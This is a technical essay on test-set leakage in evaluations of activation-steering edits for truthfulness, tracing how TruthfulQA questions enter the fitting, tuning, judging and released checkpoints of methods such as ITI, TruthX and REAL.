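# Test-set leakage when validating activation edits for truthfulness and honesty

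## Background: editing activations for truthfulness, and held-out tests

Activation editing changes what a language model writes without retraining it. As the model runs, it turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. An activation edit, or "edit", alters those numbers while the model is running. Researchers have used edits to make models less toxic, to stop them from refusing requests, and to make their answers more truthful.

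An edit for truthfulness usually starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with answers labelled true or false. The developer uses questions from the benchmark to compute the edit, to choose how strongly to apply it, and to score the edited model. If each step uses different questions, a reported gain of 20 points should be roughly the same on new questions of the same kind, apart from sampling variation. If the steps share questions, some of the gain may exist only because the edit was fitted to the test questions and their answers.

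Claimed gains of about twenty points are common. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, reported an average improvement of 20% across 13 models on TruthfulQA, the small benchmark on which most of this work relies. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Truth Forest*, raised Llama-2-7B's score from 40.8% to 74.5%. Those models are old now, but recent claims are no smaller. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, reported gains of 17 to 29 points on four open models. They computed their edit from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice split and scored it on the generation split, which contains the same questions. To judge whether a 29-point gain would hold on new questions, a reader would want to know whether any questions were left out when the edit was computed.

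### Inference-time intervention

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, breaks text into tokens and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. Part of that computation is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and attention runs through several parallel units called heads. A head projects the vector down into a small space of its own, does its mixing there, and projects the result back up. For layer $l$ with $H$ heads, and leaving out the layer's other components,

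$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l),$$

where $P$ is the projection down, $Q$ the projection up, and $\mathrm{Att}$ the mixing. LLaMA-7B, a model of early 2023, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 small spaces in which to look for something like truth.

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) examined every attention head. Their method is still a standard baseline, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) restates it in essentially its original form. ITI starts with 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which supplies several reference answers to each question. Each pair is labeled true or false. ITI runs every pair through the model and records each head's output at the last token.

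ITI then trains a linear probe for each head, a small classifier that takes the head's output $x$ and returns $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x\rangle)$, an estimated probability that the answer is true. It trains each probe on four fifths of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the remaining fifth, the validation set. Many probes were no more accurate than chance. The best one in LLaMA-7B, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. ITI ranks the heads by this validation accuracy and edits only the top $K$.

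The probes have now done their work, because the push itself comes from somewhere simpler. For each head it keeps, ITI averages the activations on true answers, averages those on false answers, and takes the difference. This is the steering direction. From here on it takes over the letter $\theta$. Write $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ in some layer, the $\mathrm{Att}$ term in the formula above. Just before the projection back up, ITI replaces $z_h$ with

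$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

Here $\theta_h$ has length one for the top $K$ heads and is zero for the rest, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength, a single number for the whole model. Including $\sigma_h$ scales the shift to each head, since heads with more widely spread activations need larger shifts.

In an invented example, a two-dimensional attention head has a mean output of (1.0, 0.2) on true answers and (0.4, −0.6) on false ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length one. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 15$, ITI adds 7.5 times that direction, or (4.5, 6.0), to the head's output at every token the model generates. Since the addition never changes, a developer can also build it into the model's bias terms and release the result as an ordinary set of weights.

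The direction that best detects a true answer may be a poor one for steering a model to produce it. Li and colleagues compared steering LLaMA-7B along a probe's weights with steering along the difference of means, tuning the strength separately for each. The model scored 30.5% without any edit, 34.8% with the probe's weights, 42.3% with the difference of means, and 31.2% with a random direction. Their explanation is that when two clouds of points are stretched, the line that best separates them need not be perpendicular to the line joining their centres.

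No theory determines the number of heads $K$ or the strength $\alpha$, so Li and colleagues swept over both and chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. As the strength increases, the score rises and then falls, because a strongly edited model starts answering "I have no comment". Benchmark labels therefore influence the choice of heads, the directions and the strength.

ITI's headline results came from two instruction-tuned relatives of LLaMA. It raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. When Skifstad and colleagues later ran it as a baseline on newer open models, the score changed by only −2 to +7 points. Leakage may not be the reason, since the models, the decoding and the automatic judge had also changed.

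### TruthfulQA and its scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Lin and colleagues wrote them to catch falsehoods that a model learns by imitating people. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. To produce 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested drafts on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this check. Each question has a source and a set of reference answers, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers by Li and colleagues' count.

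TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore be perfectly truthful, so TruthfulQA also measures whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

Lin and colleagues meant all 817 questions in the benchmark as a test, with no training portion. They intended it for models that had seen none of its questions in training or in the prompt, and they tuned nothing on it for their own baselines. An edit such as ITI departs from that intention because it has to take its training questions from the test set, and each paper can split the set differently.

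Three scores are most common in the literature. MC1 compares the probabilities the model assigns to one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, and marks the question as correct if the correct answer has the highest probability. MC2 uses all the reference answers and measures the share of their total probability that falls on the true ones. Suppose a question's true answers have probabilities 0.04 and 0.01, and its false answers have 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. If MC1 uses the likelier true answer, it gives a full mark, while MC2 gives 0.05 out of 0.10, or half.

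The third score, True\*Info, applies to answers the model writes out in full. Li and colleagues compute it by multiplying the share of answers judged truthful by the share judged informative. *SH2* (2024) describes it as the share of answers that are both. The two numbers can differ widely. For the best model in the original TruthfulQA experiments, 58% of answers were true and 63% were informative (21% true and informative, 42% false and informative), so the product is about 37%, while the share that were both is 21%. A reader comparing two papers has to check which number each one reports.

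The way answers are judged has also changed. Lin and colleagues relied on human ratings and offered a fine-tuned GPT-3 as a cheap substitute, which agreed with people on 90 to 96% of answers. Skifstad and colleagues used judges built on Llama-2-7B, while *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained new ones from a small GPT-4.1 model. Differences of a few points between papers may be partly due to the judge. Despite these changes, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) still uses True\*Info as its main measure of truthfulness.

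In January 2025 TruthfulQA's developers released a binary-choice version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Evaluators had begun showing models all the options at once, which lets a model do well by spotting the odd one out. The new version offers one correct answer and one incorrect answer, picked by hand to express the misconception at issue. Nearly all the models the developers tested did better with two options than with the old list, which suggests that the extra options had not given much away, but they still recommend the new version. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) counts 790 pairs in 37 categories, making the new version slightly smaller, because 27 questions have no hand-picked incorrect answer. It also finds that the wording of the answers still gives some of them away.

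### Training, validation and test questions

A developer uses training questions to compute the edit; in ITI, these questions train the probes. The developer then uses validation questions to choose among settings, where a setting is one full choice of heads or layers, strength, prompt and other options. Training and validation questions are both development questions. Test questions are used only to score the finished edit. For example, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* uses a tenth of TruthfulQA, split evenly into about 40 questions for computing the steering direction and about 40 for scoring.

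Forty questions give only a coarse measurement, but with just 817 available, developers are reluctant to hold out many. The usual solution is $k$-fold cross-validation, in which the developer divides the questions into $k$ equal groups, or folds, fits the edit on all but one fold, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. With six questions and three folds, one fits on questions 3 to 6 and scores on 1 and 2, then fits on 1, 2, 5 and 6 and scores on 3 and 4, and finally fits on 1 to 4 and scores on 5 and 6. Every question then has a score from an edit that was fitted without it. Because this produces three slightly different edits, the average score measures the fitting procedure rather than any single edit.

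Leakage can depend on whether folds are split by question or by answer. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using five folds of the binary-choice pairs, and kept both answers to a question in the same fold. If they had assigned the 1,580 answers to folds individually at random, the classifier would often have been trained on one answer to a question and tested on the other.

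That would have been leakage, which covers any route by which information about the test questions reaches the edit before it is scored. As a crude example, suppose a model answers four of ten questions correctly, two in each half of the set, and someone builds an "edit" that stores the right answers to the first five. Scored on all ten, the edited model gets seven right, a gain of 30 points. Scored on the second five, it gets two right, exactly as before. A steering direction is much less precise than a list of stored answers and should not be expected to leak on this scale, but its leakage also inflates the score.

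Selection bias is subtler because it can occur without stored answers or bad intent. It is the upward error in a score that was itself used to choose the winner. If ten settings each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on its own 100 questions, their scores will vary by about five points either way. The best score will be between 57% and 58% on average. Choosing the setting with that score does no harm, since all ten are equally good, but reporting the score as a measure of how well the setting works is a mistake, because its expected score on fresh questions is still 50%. When all ten settings are tested on the same 100 questions, their random errors are partly shared, so the bias is smaller.

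Choosing a setting by its score on the test questions is one form of leakage, because the choice carries information about those questions into the edit. The winning validation score is also subject to selection bias, even if the test questions were never used. In both cases, the unedited model usually isn't fitted or selected this way, so its score is unaffected and the reported gain includes the entire error.

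### Truthfulness and honesty

Papers in this field use "truthful" and "honest" almost interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A truthful model gives answers that are correct, or at least not false. An honest model says what it internally represents as true, whether or not it is right. Someone who believes that a broken mirror brings bad luck, and says so, is honest but mistaken. *Truthful AI* (2021) set out the distinction early on, and Lin and colleagues cite it when describing their own benchmark as a measure of truthfulness.

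*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Ren and colleagues take the model's belief to be its answer to a neutral question, provided the answer stays consistent when they ask again. They then pressure the model to say something else and compare its statement with its belief to measure honesty, and its belief with the facts to measure accuracy. Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues complain that developers often treat truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty when they mostly measure accuracy.

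Most edits named for honesty have been scored this way. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) derives a "dishonesty direction" from models trained to give wrong answers, adds it to an ordinary model, and counts incorrect responses on held-out TruthfulQA questions. "Wrong-answer direction" would describe what was measured equally well. Li and colleagues also had honesty in mind with ITI, since they wanted to bring what a model says into line with what it knows, but True\*Info cannot distinguish an edit that does this from one that nudges the model toward the kind of answer TruthfulQA marks as true.

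Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) are an exception. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, they scored their edit on MASK itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0, and six of the seven models scored higher with their edit than with no edit or a single-layer edit. But they chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported the average over the whole benchmark, including that quarter, so the test was not fully held out. The overlap probably explains little of the result. If the edit had done nothing on the other three quarters, the score on the tuning quarter would have had to rise by almost 69 points to produce Llama's overall gain of 17.2.

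## Tracing every place where benchmark labels enter an edit

Góral and colleagues stated which quarter of MASK they used to choose their settings, so a reader could work out how much the overlap mattered. Most papers scatter this information, with the split in an appendix, the edit strength in the results and the prompt in the code. Someone checking an edit therefore starts by collecting it in a table, with one row for each decision that shaped the edit or its score. Each row lists the questions that informed the decision and whether the reported score includes those questions.

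Cross-validation complicates the last entry, because every question then serves for development in one fold and for testing in another. The ledger has to treat each fold's edit separately. Suppose an edit rests on decisions 1 to $n$, decision $i$ drew on a set of questions $D_i$, and the developer scores the edit on a test set $T$. The edit is free of overlap when

$$(D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_n) \cap T = \varnothing.$$

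A developer might compute one direction from half A of the benchmark and score it on half B, then compute another from B and score it on A. Neither direction leaks test labels, because each is scored on questions that weren't used to compute it. But if the developer then uses validation results from both halves to choose a strength of 15 for both edits, labels leak through the strength, because questions in each half helped set the strength of the edit scored on that half.

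One can find the rows by tracing each number in the finished edit back to its origin. A value in the code with no recorded origin counts as unknown rather than clean. If a value was copied from an earlier paper, and that paper's team chose it using TruthfulQA, the questions they used belong in the row too.

### The ledger for ITI

Li and colleagues evaluated ITI by two-fold cross-validation and split each development half 4:1 into training and validation data.

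| Decision | Questions behind it | Does the edit answer them in the reported score? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | Training part of the development half | No |
| Ranking of heads | Validation part of the development half | No |
| Steering direction | Development half | No |
| Scale of each head, $\sigma$ | Development half | No |
| Number of heads, $K = 48$ | 81 questions, 10% of the benchmark | Almost certainly |
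| Strength, $\alpha = 15$ | The same 81 questions | Almost certainly |
| Difference of means instead of probe weights | TruthfulQA scores of the rival directions | Probably |
| Prompt and its examples | Six stock examples from outside the benchmark | No |
| Main metric, True\*Info | None; the benchmark's usual measure | No |
| Automatic judge | All of TruthfulQA's questions | Yes, but through the marking |

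The entries for $K$ and $\alpha$ are the weak ones. Li and colleagues chose both values using the 81 questions, then kept them fixed for the two-fold evaluation. A clean test would require removing those 81 questions from the scored halves, and they don't mention doing so. The method's public repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, supports this reading. Its two-fold command for testing ITI on LLaMA-7B already sets 48 heads and a strength of 15.

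The paper's appendix states that no test data leaks. This is true of the probes, the ranking and the directions, because the 4:1 split is entirely inside the development half, but not of $K$ and $\alpha$, which came from outside that split. The effect is small, though, because the 81 questions are a tenth of the benchmark. If tuning had raised the score on them by as much as ten points, the overall score would be one point too high, compared with a reported gain of 32.6 points for Alpaca.

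The choice of direction is easy to miss as a use of benchmark labels because it looks like part of the method. Li and colleagues compared the difference of means with other candidate directions on TruthfulQA itself. There were few candidates and the difference of means won by 7.5 points, so luck on particular questions probably had little effect on the result. The choice still belongs on the list because nearly every later method adopted the difference of means.

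The scale $\sigma$ is worth checking in any code that an auditor can run. Computing the spread of activations along a known direction takes no labels, so a developer may see no harm in using all the questions. This would leak information into the edit about how the model's activations vary on the test questions, but not about which answers are correct. This leak is much weaker than a leak of labels, but it is simple to avoid.

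*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows ITI's procedure and places six question-and-answer examples in the prompt before each test question. Such examples cause leakage only if they come from the benchmark, as they often do in few-shot prompting, a common alternative to editing. One strong version of few-shot prompting fills the prompt with 50 answered examples in the style of the test. A developer who takes these from TruthfulQA has to remove their questions from the test set.

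### Three later methods

Later methods fit more parts than ITI, so they have more rows. *TruthX* (Zhang and colleagues) replaces ITI's simple averages with a trained network. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses several directions and varies the strength with the activation. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for better heads to edit.

| Decision | TruthX | Adaptive Activation Steering | REAL |
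|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the edit | 306 questions per fold; clean | 40 questions, or 408 per fold; clean | 326 questions; clean |
| Ranking heads or modules | 102 validation questions per fold; clean | A fifth of the development answers; clean | 82 validation questions; clean |
| Number edited | 10, by validation score; overlap across folds likely | Grid search; questions unclear | 48, as in ITI |
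| Strength | 1.0 or 4.5, by validation score; overlap across folds likely | Grid search; questions unclear | 15, as in ITI |
| Sizes special to the method | 1,024 latent dimensions; questions unclear | Number of clusters; questions unclear | 32 codes, 8 units; highest reported scores |
| Judge of written answers | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuned davinci-002 | gpt-5-mini with written instructions |

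TruthX edits activations using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This autoencoder has one encoder for a "truthful" space, another for a "semantic" space, and a decoder that combines them. Training pulls true answers together in the truthful space and pushes false ones away from them. The direction $\delta$ runs from the average false answer to the average true one in that space. When the model is running, TruthX decodes each activation once with $\delta$ added and once with $\delta$ subtracted, then adds $\alpha$ times the difference to the original activation. It does this at the ten modules with the best probing accuracy, out of 64 in a 32-layer model.

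In each fold, Zhang and colleagues used 408 questions for development, with one true and one false answer to each, and tested on the other half. They split the development questions 3:1 into training and validation sets, and chose the number of modules and the strength by performance on the validation set. Within a single fold, this would keep the test questions out of the choice. But they report one number of modules and one strength per task for the whole benchmark, and they count non-answers out of 817, so they scored every question. The validation questions of one fold were test questions in the other. If they looked at both validation sets before settling on ten modules, they used up to 204 questions both to choose the setting and to test it. The row would be free of this leakage only if they had chosen the settings separately in each fold and arrived at the same values.

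In Zhang and colleagues' sweep over one, five and ten modules and positive strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, True\*Info rises with every increase in either the number of modules or the strength. The top score, 65.45% with ten modules at strength 1.0, is also the headline result. Because the trend is so steady, tuning on almost any validation set would have led to the same setting, so the match is only weak evidence that someone chose it by its test score.

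Zhang and colleagues' test of different latent sizes gives more direct evidence. A version with 512 latent dimensions reached 67.33% True\*Info, nearly two points above the main version with 1,024. If they had chosen the size by that score alone, they would have reported the smaller version. But the larger version did better on all three multiple-choice measures (54.22% against 53.12% on MC1), so they could still have chosen the size using those.

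Zhang and colleagues used an editing strength of 1.0 when the model wrote its answers and 4.5 for multiple choice. The 65.45% True\*Info and the 54.22% MC1 therefore come from two differently edited models, and a user who wants one model cannot expect both scores. A ledger should give each metric its own row whenever the settings differ between metrics.

The wording of the paper leaves the direction slightly open. It defines $\delta$ by averages over "the entire dataset". If this means the development half, the direction is clean. If it means all 817 questions, test labels entered it directly. The aim of keeping training and test questions apart, which Zhang and colleagues state twice, favours the first reading. (Weights released for public use are a separate case, since their developer has less reason to hold any questions back.)

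TruthX still reached 63.77% True\*Info with only 30 questions for training and 10 for validation, which is also evidence against a large leak through fitting. If its gain had depended on learning the labels of the test questions, the score should have fallen far more. This small run doesn't rule out leakage through the choice of strength and number of modules, unless Zhang and colleagues made that choice again using the ten validation questions.

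Later comparisons report much lower scores for TruthX. Its own paper reports that MC1 rose from 34.64% to 54.22% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Zhan and colleagues report 28.52% for the unedited model and 31.54% with TruthX. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, report 39.1% and 42.8%. The two unedited scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat differ by six points, so the evaluations must have differed. The gains on that model differ by more than 15 points, which a choice among a handful of settings is unlikely to explain. The cause is probably something else, perhaps the prompt, the scoring or the way each team ran the baseline.

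**Adaptive Activation Steering.** This method starts by computing a separate direction for each question, from its true and false answers. A clustering algorithm sorts these directions into groups, and the method trains a set of probes for each group. At run time, a head's probe estimates how truthful the current activation looks. If the estimate is $p$, the method adds

$$\alpha\,(1 - p + \beta)\,v,$$

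where $v$ is the steering vector and $\beta$ a constant, so that activations that look less truthful get a larger push. Benchmark labels can thus enter through the clusters, the probes, the ranking of heads within each cluster, the number of clusters, $K$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

In their few-shot regime, Wang, Chen and colleagues train on 40 questions, or 5% of TruthfulQA, and LLaMA-7B's True\*Info rises from 23.0% to 39.1%. In their full-data regime, they use two folds with 408 training questions each, and True\*Info rises from 23.1% to 42.3%. The few-shot regime achieves most of the gain with a tenth of the questions. The comparison is not exact, because in that regime they also duplicated examples and took activations from the last tenth of each answer's tokens instead of the final token.

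In the full-data regime, Adaptive Activation Steering runs a separate grid search for each direction it compares, but its account of the results does not specify which questions the search used. If the search used the test folds, every method would have gained some advantage, so the leakage would distort the ranking among methods less than the gain over the unedited model, which has nothing to tune. The advantage would still not be quite equal, because Adaptive Activation Steering has two more settings than ITI, the number of clusters and $\beta$, which give its search more chances to find a combination that scores well by luck.

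The probe training has a leak, but it cannot inflate the test score. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe splitting the labelled answers 4:1 at random, without keeping the answers to a question together. A probe's validation accuracy may therefore be inflated, and the method may edit the wrong heads. But the split uses only the development half, so the leak gives the edit no information about the test half. Choosing poor heads would lower the test score, if it had any effect.

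**REAL**, by Zhan and colleagues, keeps ITI's difference-of-means vectors in its main version but selects heads differently. For each head, it trains an autoencoder that turns an activation into a string of eight symbols, each from a codebook of 32. Two small sequence models then learn which strings are typical of true answers and which are typical of false ones. A head ranks high if the ratio of the two models' likelihoods separates true from false answers well on the 82 validation questions. REAL edits the top 48 heads and applies stronger edits to those that rank higher.

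REAL takes its number of heads and its strength from ITI, which chose them using 81 questions. About half of those questions are probably among the 409 that Zhan and colleagues use for testing. Other values would have given REAL a higher score. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the paper's main MC1 score is 36.97%, but its own sweeps show 40.68% with 30 heads and 42.84% with a strength of 20. Anyone choosing by test score would have reported one of those results, so this is good evidence that Zhan and colleagues did not tune these two settings on the reported questions.

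Zhan and colleagues tried five codebook sizes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, and the size they adopted has the highest MC1 on both models. Those scores, 42.11% and 45.59%, are also the headline results, so the sweep evidently used the same test questions. The unedited models scored 38.56% and 39.53%. The second-best codebook sizes scored 39.17% and 41.74%, which would have cut Llama's gain from 3.6 points to 0.6 and Qwen's from 6.1 to 2.2. The number of symbols mattered even more, since both edited models scored below their unedited versions with 4 or 16 symbols instead of 8.

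Zhan and colleagues call the adopted values defaults and do not say how they chose them. Results on the validation questions may have favoured the same sizes, and the gaps for the number of symbols, up to ten points on 409 questions, are too wide for chance alone. Still, this row of the ledger is a probable overlap, and the gains on these two models deserve less trust than a clean split of 326, 82 and 409 questions would suggest. In the method's favour, it used the same sizes for all the models, which left less room for choice than a separate search for each.

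Other recent papers also mix inherited settings with unexplained ones. Liao and colleagues follow ITI's two-fold procedure, keep $K = 48$, and fix the maximum strength at 20 without saying which questions they used to choose it. Their plot shows slightly higher scores beyond 48 heads, so they did not choose $K$ to maximize the score. They also use an unusual source of labels, training the edit to prefer the answer that TruthfulQA marks as best for each question over the other true answers. This is legitimate when the edit is tested on held-out questions, but the distinction is specific to TruthfulQA and may partly explain the high MC1 of 63.3%.

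A simple split of the benchmark can keep test labels out of an edit. *DISCO* (2025) divides the updated TruthfulQA into 376 training, 171 validation and 243 test questions, so every setting can be chosen without the test questions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimates directions on 408 questions and measures steering on the other 409, keeping all answers to a question in the same set. For *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues set aside half of the benchmark for the final test and divide the other half 4:1 between training the probes and ranking the heads.

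*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a study of steering that is not limited to truthfulness, repeats its central comparison over five random splits, each time choosing the layers and strength on validation questions alone and scoring on separate test questions. Its preferred sources of activations kept their advantage in every model, with gains of 0.20 to 0.41 in the rate of successful steering on the held-out questions. A developer who has already tuned on the test questions can run this kind of check afterwards, but it won't remove any influence the earlier scores had on the method's general design.

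### The automatic judge

True\*Info depends on a model that grades the answers, and this model has usually seen the test questions. Lin and colleagues made GPT-judge by fine-tuning GPT-3 on questions from TruthfulQA itself, each paired with an answer and a true or false label. They wanted it to grade only this benchmark, so they tested it on answers from new sources rather than on new questions. It agreed with human raters on 90% of answers from UnifiedQA, a family of models whose answers it had not trained on, and on 89.5% of answers written by people.

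Training a judge on benchmark answers is not leakage in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't give the edited model those answers. A judge that has learned the correct answer to a question about broken mirrors, for example, grades both the edited and unedited models more accurately. MC1 and MC2 are computed directly from the model's probabilities, so no judge can inflate them.

The judge can inflate an edit's measured gain when both learn from TruthfulQA's reference answers, because some wording recurs across questions. For example, the benchmark's preferred answers use "nothing in particular" to describe what happened to Avril Lavigne, what happened to Paul McCartney on November 9, 1966, and what happens to ships in the Bermuda Triangle. If an edit makes a model more likely to write that phrase, and the judge has learned that true answers often contain it, the edited model may earn marks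 for the phrase even on questions that weren't used to make the edit. The unedited model gets no such advantage, so the error adds to the measured gain even when development and test questions are kept separate.

Tuning makes this worse. A developer who uses the judge's scores to choose the edit's strength will sometimes choose a setting because the judge overrates its answers. Testing on new questions won't reveal this mistake unless a different grader, preferably a human, scores the answers.

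Li and colleagues did check this, by marking answers from LLaMA-7B with and without ITI, without knowing which model had written which. GPT-judge overrated truthfulness slightly and underrated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it favoured either version. They thought this was because ITI changes the style of the answers very little. That reasoning is sensible, but it also means the result does not carry over to an edit that changes style a great deal.

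It also doesn't carry over to a different judge, and OpenAI has since retired the original. According to the instructions in *honest_llama*, users should fine-tune davinci-002 on TruthfulQA to make their own pair of judges, as Wang, Chen and colleagues did for *Adaptive Activation Steering*, and their scores will differ from ITI's as a result. But davinci-002 is now deprecated too. The newer judges in *IDEEA*, in the work of Skifstad and colleagues and in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* were also trained on TruthfulQA, so all of them could give higher scores to the same phrases that the edit makes more likely.

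Zhan and colleagues avoided this by judging answers with gpt-5-mini, which they gave written instructions instead of fine-tuning it on the benchmark. As a result, their scores can't be compared with anyone else's. Their instructions count a correct but bare reply such as "No, that's false" as uninformative. They rated only 5.27% of the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers as informative, while Zhang and colleagues, using fine-tuned GPT-3 judges, found 86.29%. The same unedited model's True\*Info score is 1.75% in Zhan and colleagues' paper and 31.90% in Zhang and colleagues'. The two papers may also have used different prompts.

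Wang, Chen and colleagues had ten human experts rate answers for truthfulness, and their study is the best evidence of how far a judge can distort a gain.

| Model | Unedited, judge | Edited, judge | Unedited, people | Edited, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 23.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.8% | 73.3% | 57.1% | 71.1% |

The edit raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness score by 34.0 points when the judge scored the answers, but by 24.5 points, over a quarter less, when experts did. The judge and the experts gave the unedited model almost exactly the same score, so nearly all the disagreement came from the edited answers, as one would expect if the edit had moved the model toward wording that the judge rates highly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gain was larger under the experts' scoring, at 14.0 points against 11.5, but that difference is well within the margins of error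 of four to six points that Wang, Chen and colleagues give for the human scores.

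## Released checkpoints fitted on the whole benchmark

Two-fold cross-validation produces two edits, but users want a single model. To provide one, a developer can rerun the same fitting procedure on every question in the benchmark and release the resulting weights or directions as a full-data checkpoint.

Fitting the released checkpoint on the whole benchmark is sound for users. Someone who asks the model about a medicine gains nothing if the developer leaves 408 questions on topics like broken mirrors out of the fit, and may lose a little because averages over fewer answers are noisier. The cross-validated score is still the best estimate of how the released model will do on new questions of the same kind. If the developer keeps the settings the same, fitting on all the data should work about as well as fitting on half, or slightly better. TruthX's run on 40 questions suggests that the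 extra data matter little.

A full-data checkpoint's score on TruthfulQA is not a valid test result, because the edit was fitted on every question in the benchmark. Suppose a procedure averages 50% in cross-validation and the full-data checkpoint then scores 56% on the same 817 questions. The extra data may explain some of the six-point gain and fitting on the test questions the rest, but running the checkpoint on TruthfulQA again cannot separate the two. The figure to quote for the released model is therefore the cross-validated average of 50%.

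IBM's tutorial notebook *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* contains almost exactly this mistake. IBM shuffles the 817 questions, sets 20 aside and fits ITI to LLaMA-7B on the other 797, which supply 2,539 true and 3,252 false answers. It generates sample answers to the 20 held-out questions but computes MC1 on all 817, so the edit was fitted on 97.6% of the test questions. MC1 rises from 27.5% to 34.0%, or about 53 more questions answered correctly. Scoring only the 20 held-out questions would have avoided the leakage, but the result would have been too coarse to be useful because each question is worth five percentage points. Fitting on half of the benchmark and scoring on the other half would have given a score without leakage on about 400 questions.

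The notebook's breakdown by category suggests that the edit stored few individual answers. MC1 fell in 12 of the benchmark's 38 categories, and in one of them, confusions between places, it dropped from 46.7% to 6.7%. Such a large drop would be unlikely if the edit had memorised its questions. How much of the 6.5-point gain would carry over to new questions is still unknown.

### What the TruthX and ITI releases contain

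Zhang and colleagues released TruthX in two forms. One is a set of separate TruthX files for 13 models, which users load alongside the original weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat has two of these files, named fold1 and fold2. The evaluation script takes both, together with a data file for the first fold and an option that turns on two-fold scoring. Zhang and colleagues say these files reproduce the results in their paper.

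The other form is a single Llama-2-7B-Chat model with TruthX "baked in", which a user can download and run like any other model. Unlike ITI's constant vector, TruthX's edit depends on the activation, so the release has to include the encoder and decoder, and according to the loading instructions, users should let it run its own code. On the model's page, Zhang and colleagues repeat the headline gain from their paper but don't name a fold or the questions used for fitting. The model could contain the edit from fold1, the one from fold2, or a third fitted on everything. In the first two cases, half of TruthfulQA is still unseen, but a user would have to know which half it is before testing on it.

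The public ITI models come with even less information, and neither developer mentions a split. likenneth describes the intervention in *honest_llama2_chat_7B* as "learned from TruthfulQA" and built into a Llama-2 model. For the later *honest_llama_7B*, jujipotle lists TruthfulQA as the dataset and gives the strength (15) and the number of heads (48).

| Release | What the developers document | Questions used for fitting |
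|---|---|---|
| TruthX fold files | Two files, a two-fold script and a fold data file | Half of TruthfulQA each |
| TruthX baked into Llama-2-7B-Chat | The average gain over 13 models | Not established |
| ITI baked into Llama-2-7B-Chat | That the edit comes from TruthfulQA | Not established |
| ITI baked into LLaMA-7B | Strength, number of heads, dataset | Not established |

The developers probably fitted the three baked-in models on all 817 questions, since the models are meant to give the public the best edit available, but this is a guess about their habits. For an evaluation, it is safer to assume that a checkpoint was fitted on every question until someone shows otherwise.

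Both ITI pages also suggest the same example prompt, "I ate a cherry seed. Will a cherry tree grow in my stomach?" TruthfulQA includes a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and lists "You grow watermelons in your stomach" among the false answers. A sensible reply about the cherry seed is therefore weak evidence of how the edit handles unfamiliar material.

### A baseline taken from a public checkpoint

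Checkpoints fitted on the whole benchmark can end up as baselines in other papers. For their main comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues downloaded likenneth's model with ITI baked in and scored it on TruthfulQA, rather than refitting ITI on their own folds.

| | Unedited | ITI checkpoint | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 36.96% | 41.74% | 72.95% |
| Informative | 86.29% | 77.72% | 89.72% |
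| True\*Info | 31.90% | 32.44% | 65.45% |
| MC1 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 54.22% |

If likenneth fitted the checkpoint on the whole benchmark, the fitting data included every question in this test, yet the checkpoint gained only half a point of True\*Info. On MC1, both models answered 283 of 817 questions correctly (34.64%). The edit produced 39 more truthful answers and 70 fewer informative ones, and Zhang and colleagues counted 187 replies along the lines of "I have no comment". A reader who checks for leakage by looking for suspiciously high scores would overlook this row.

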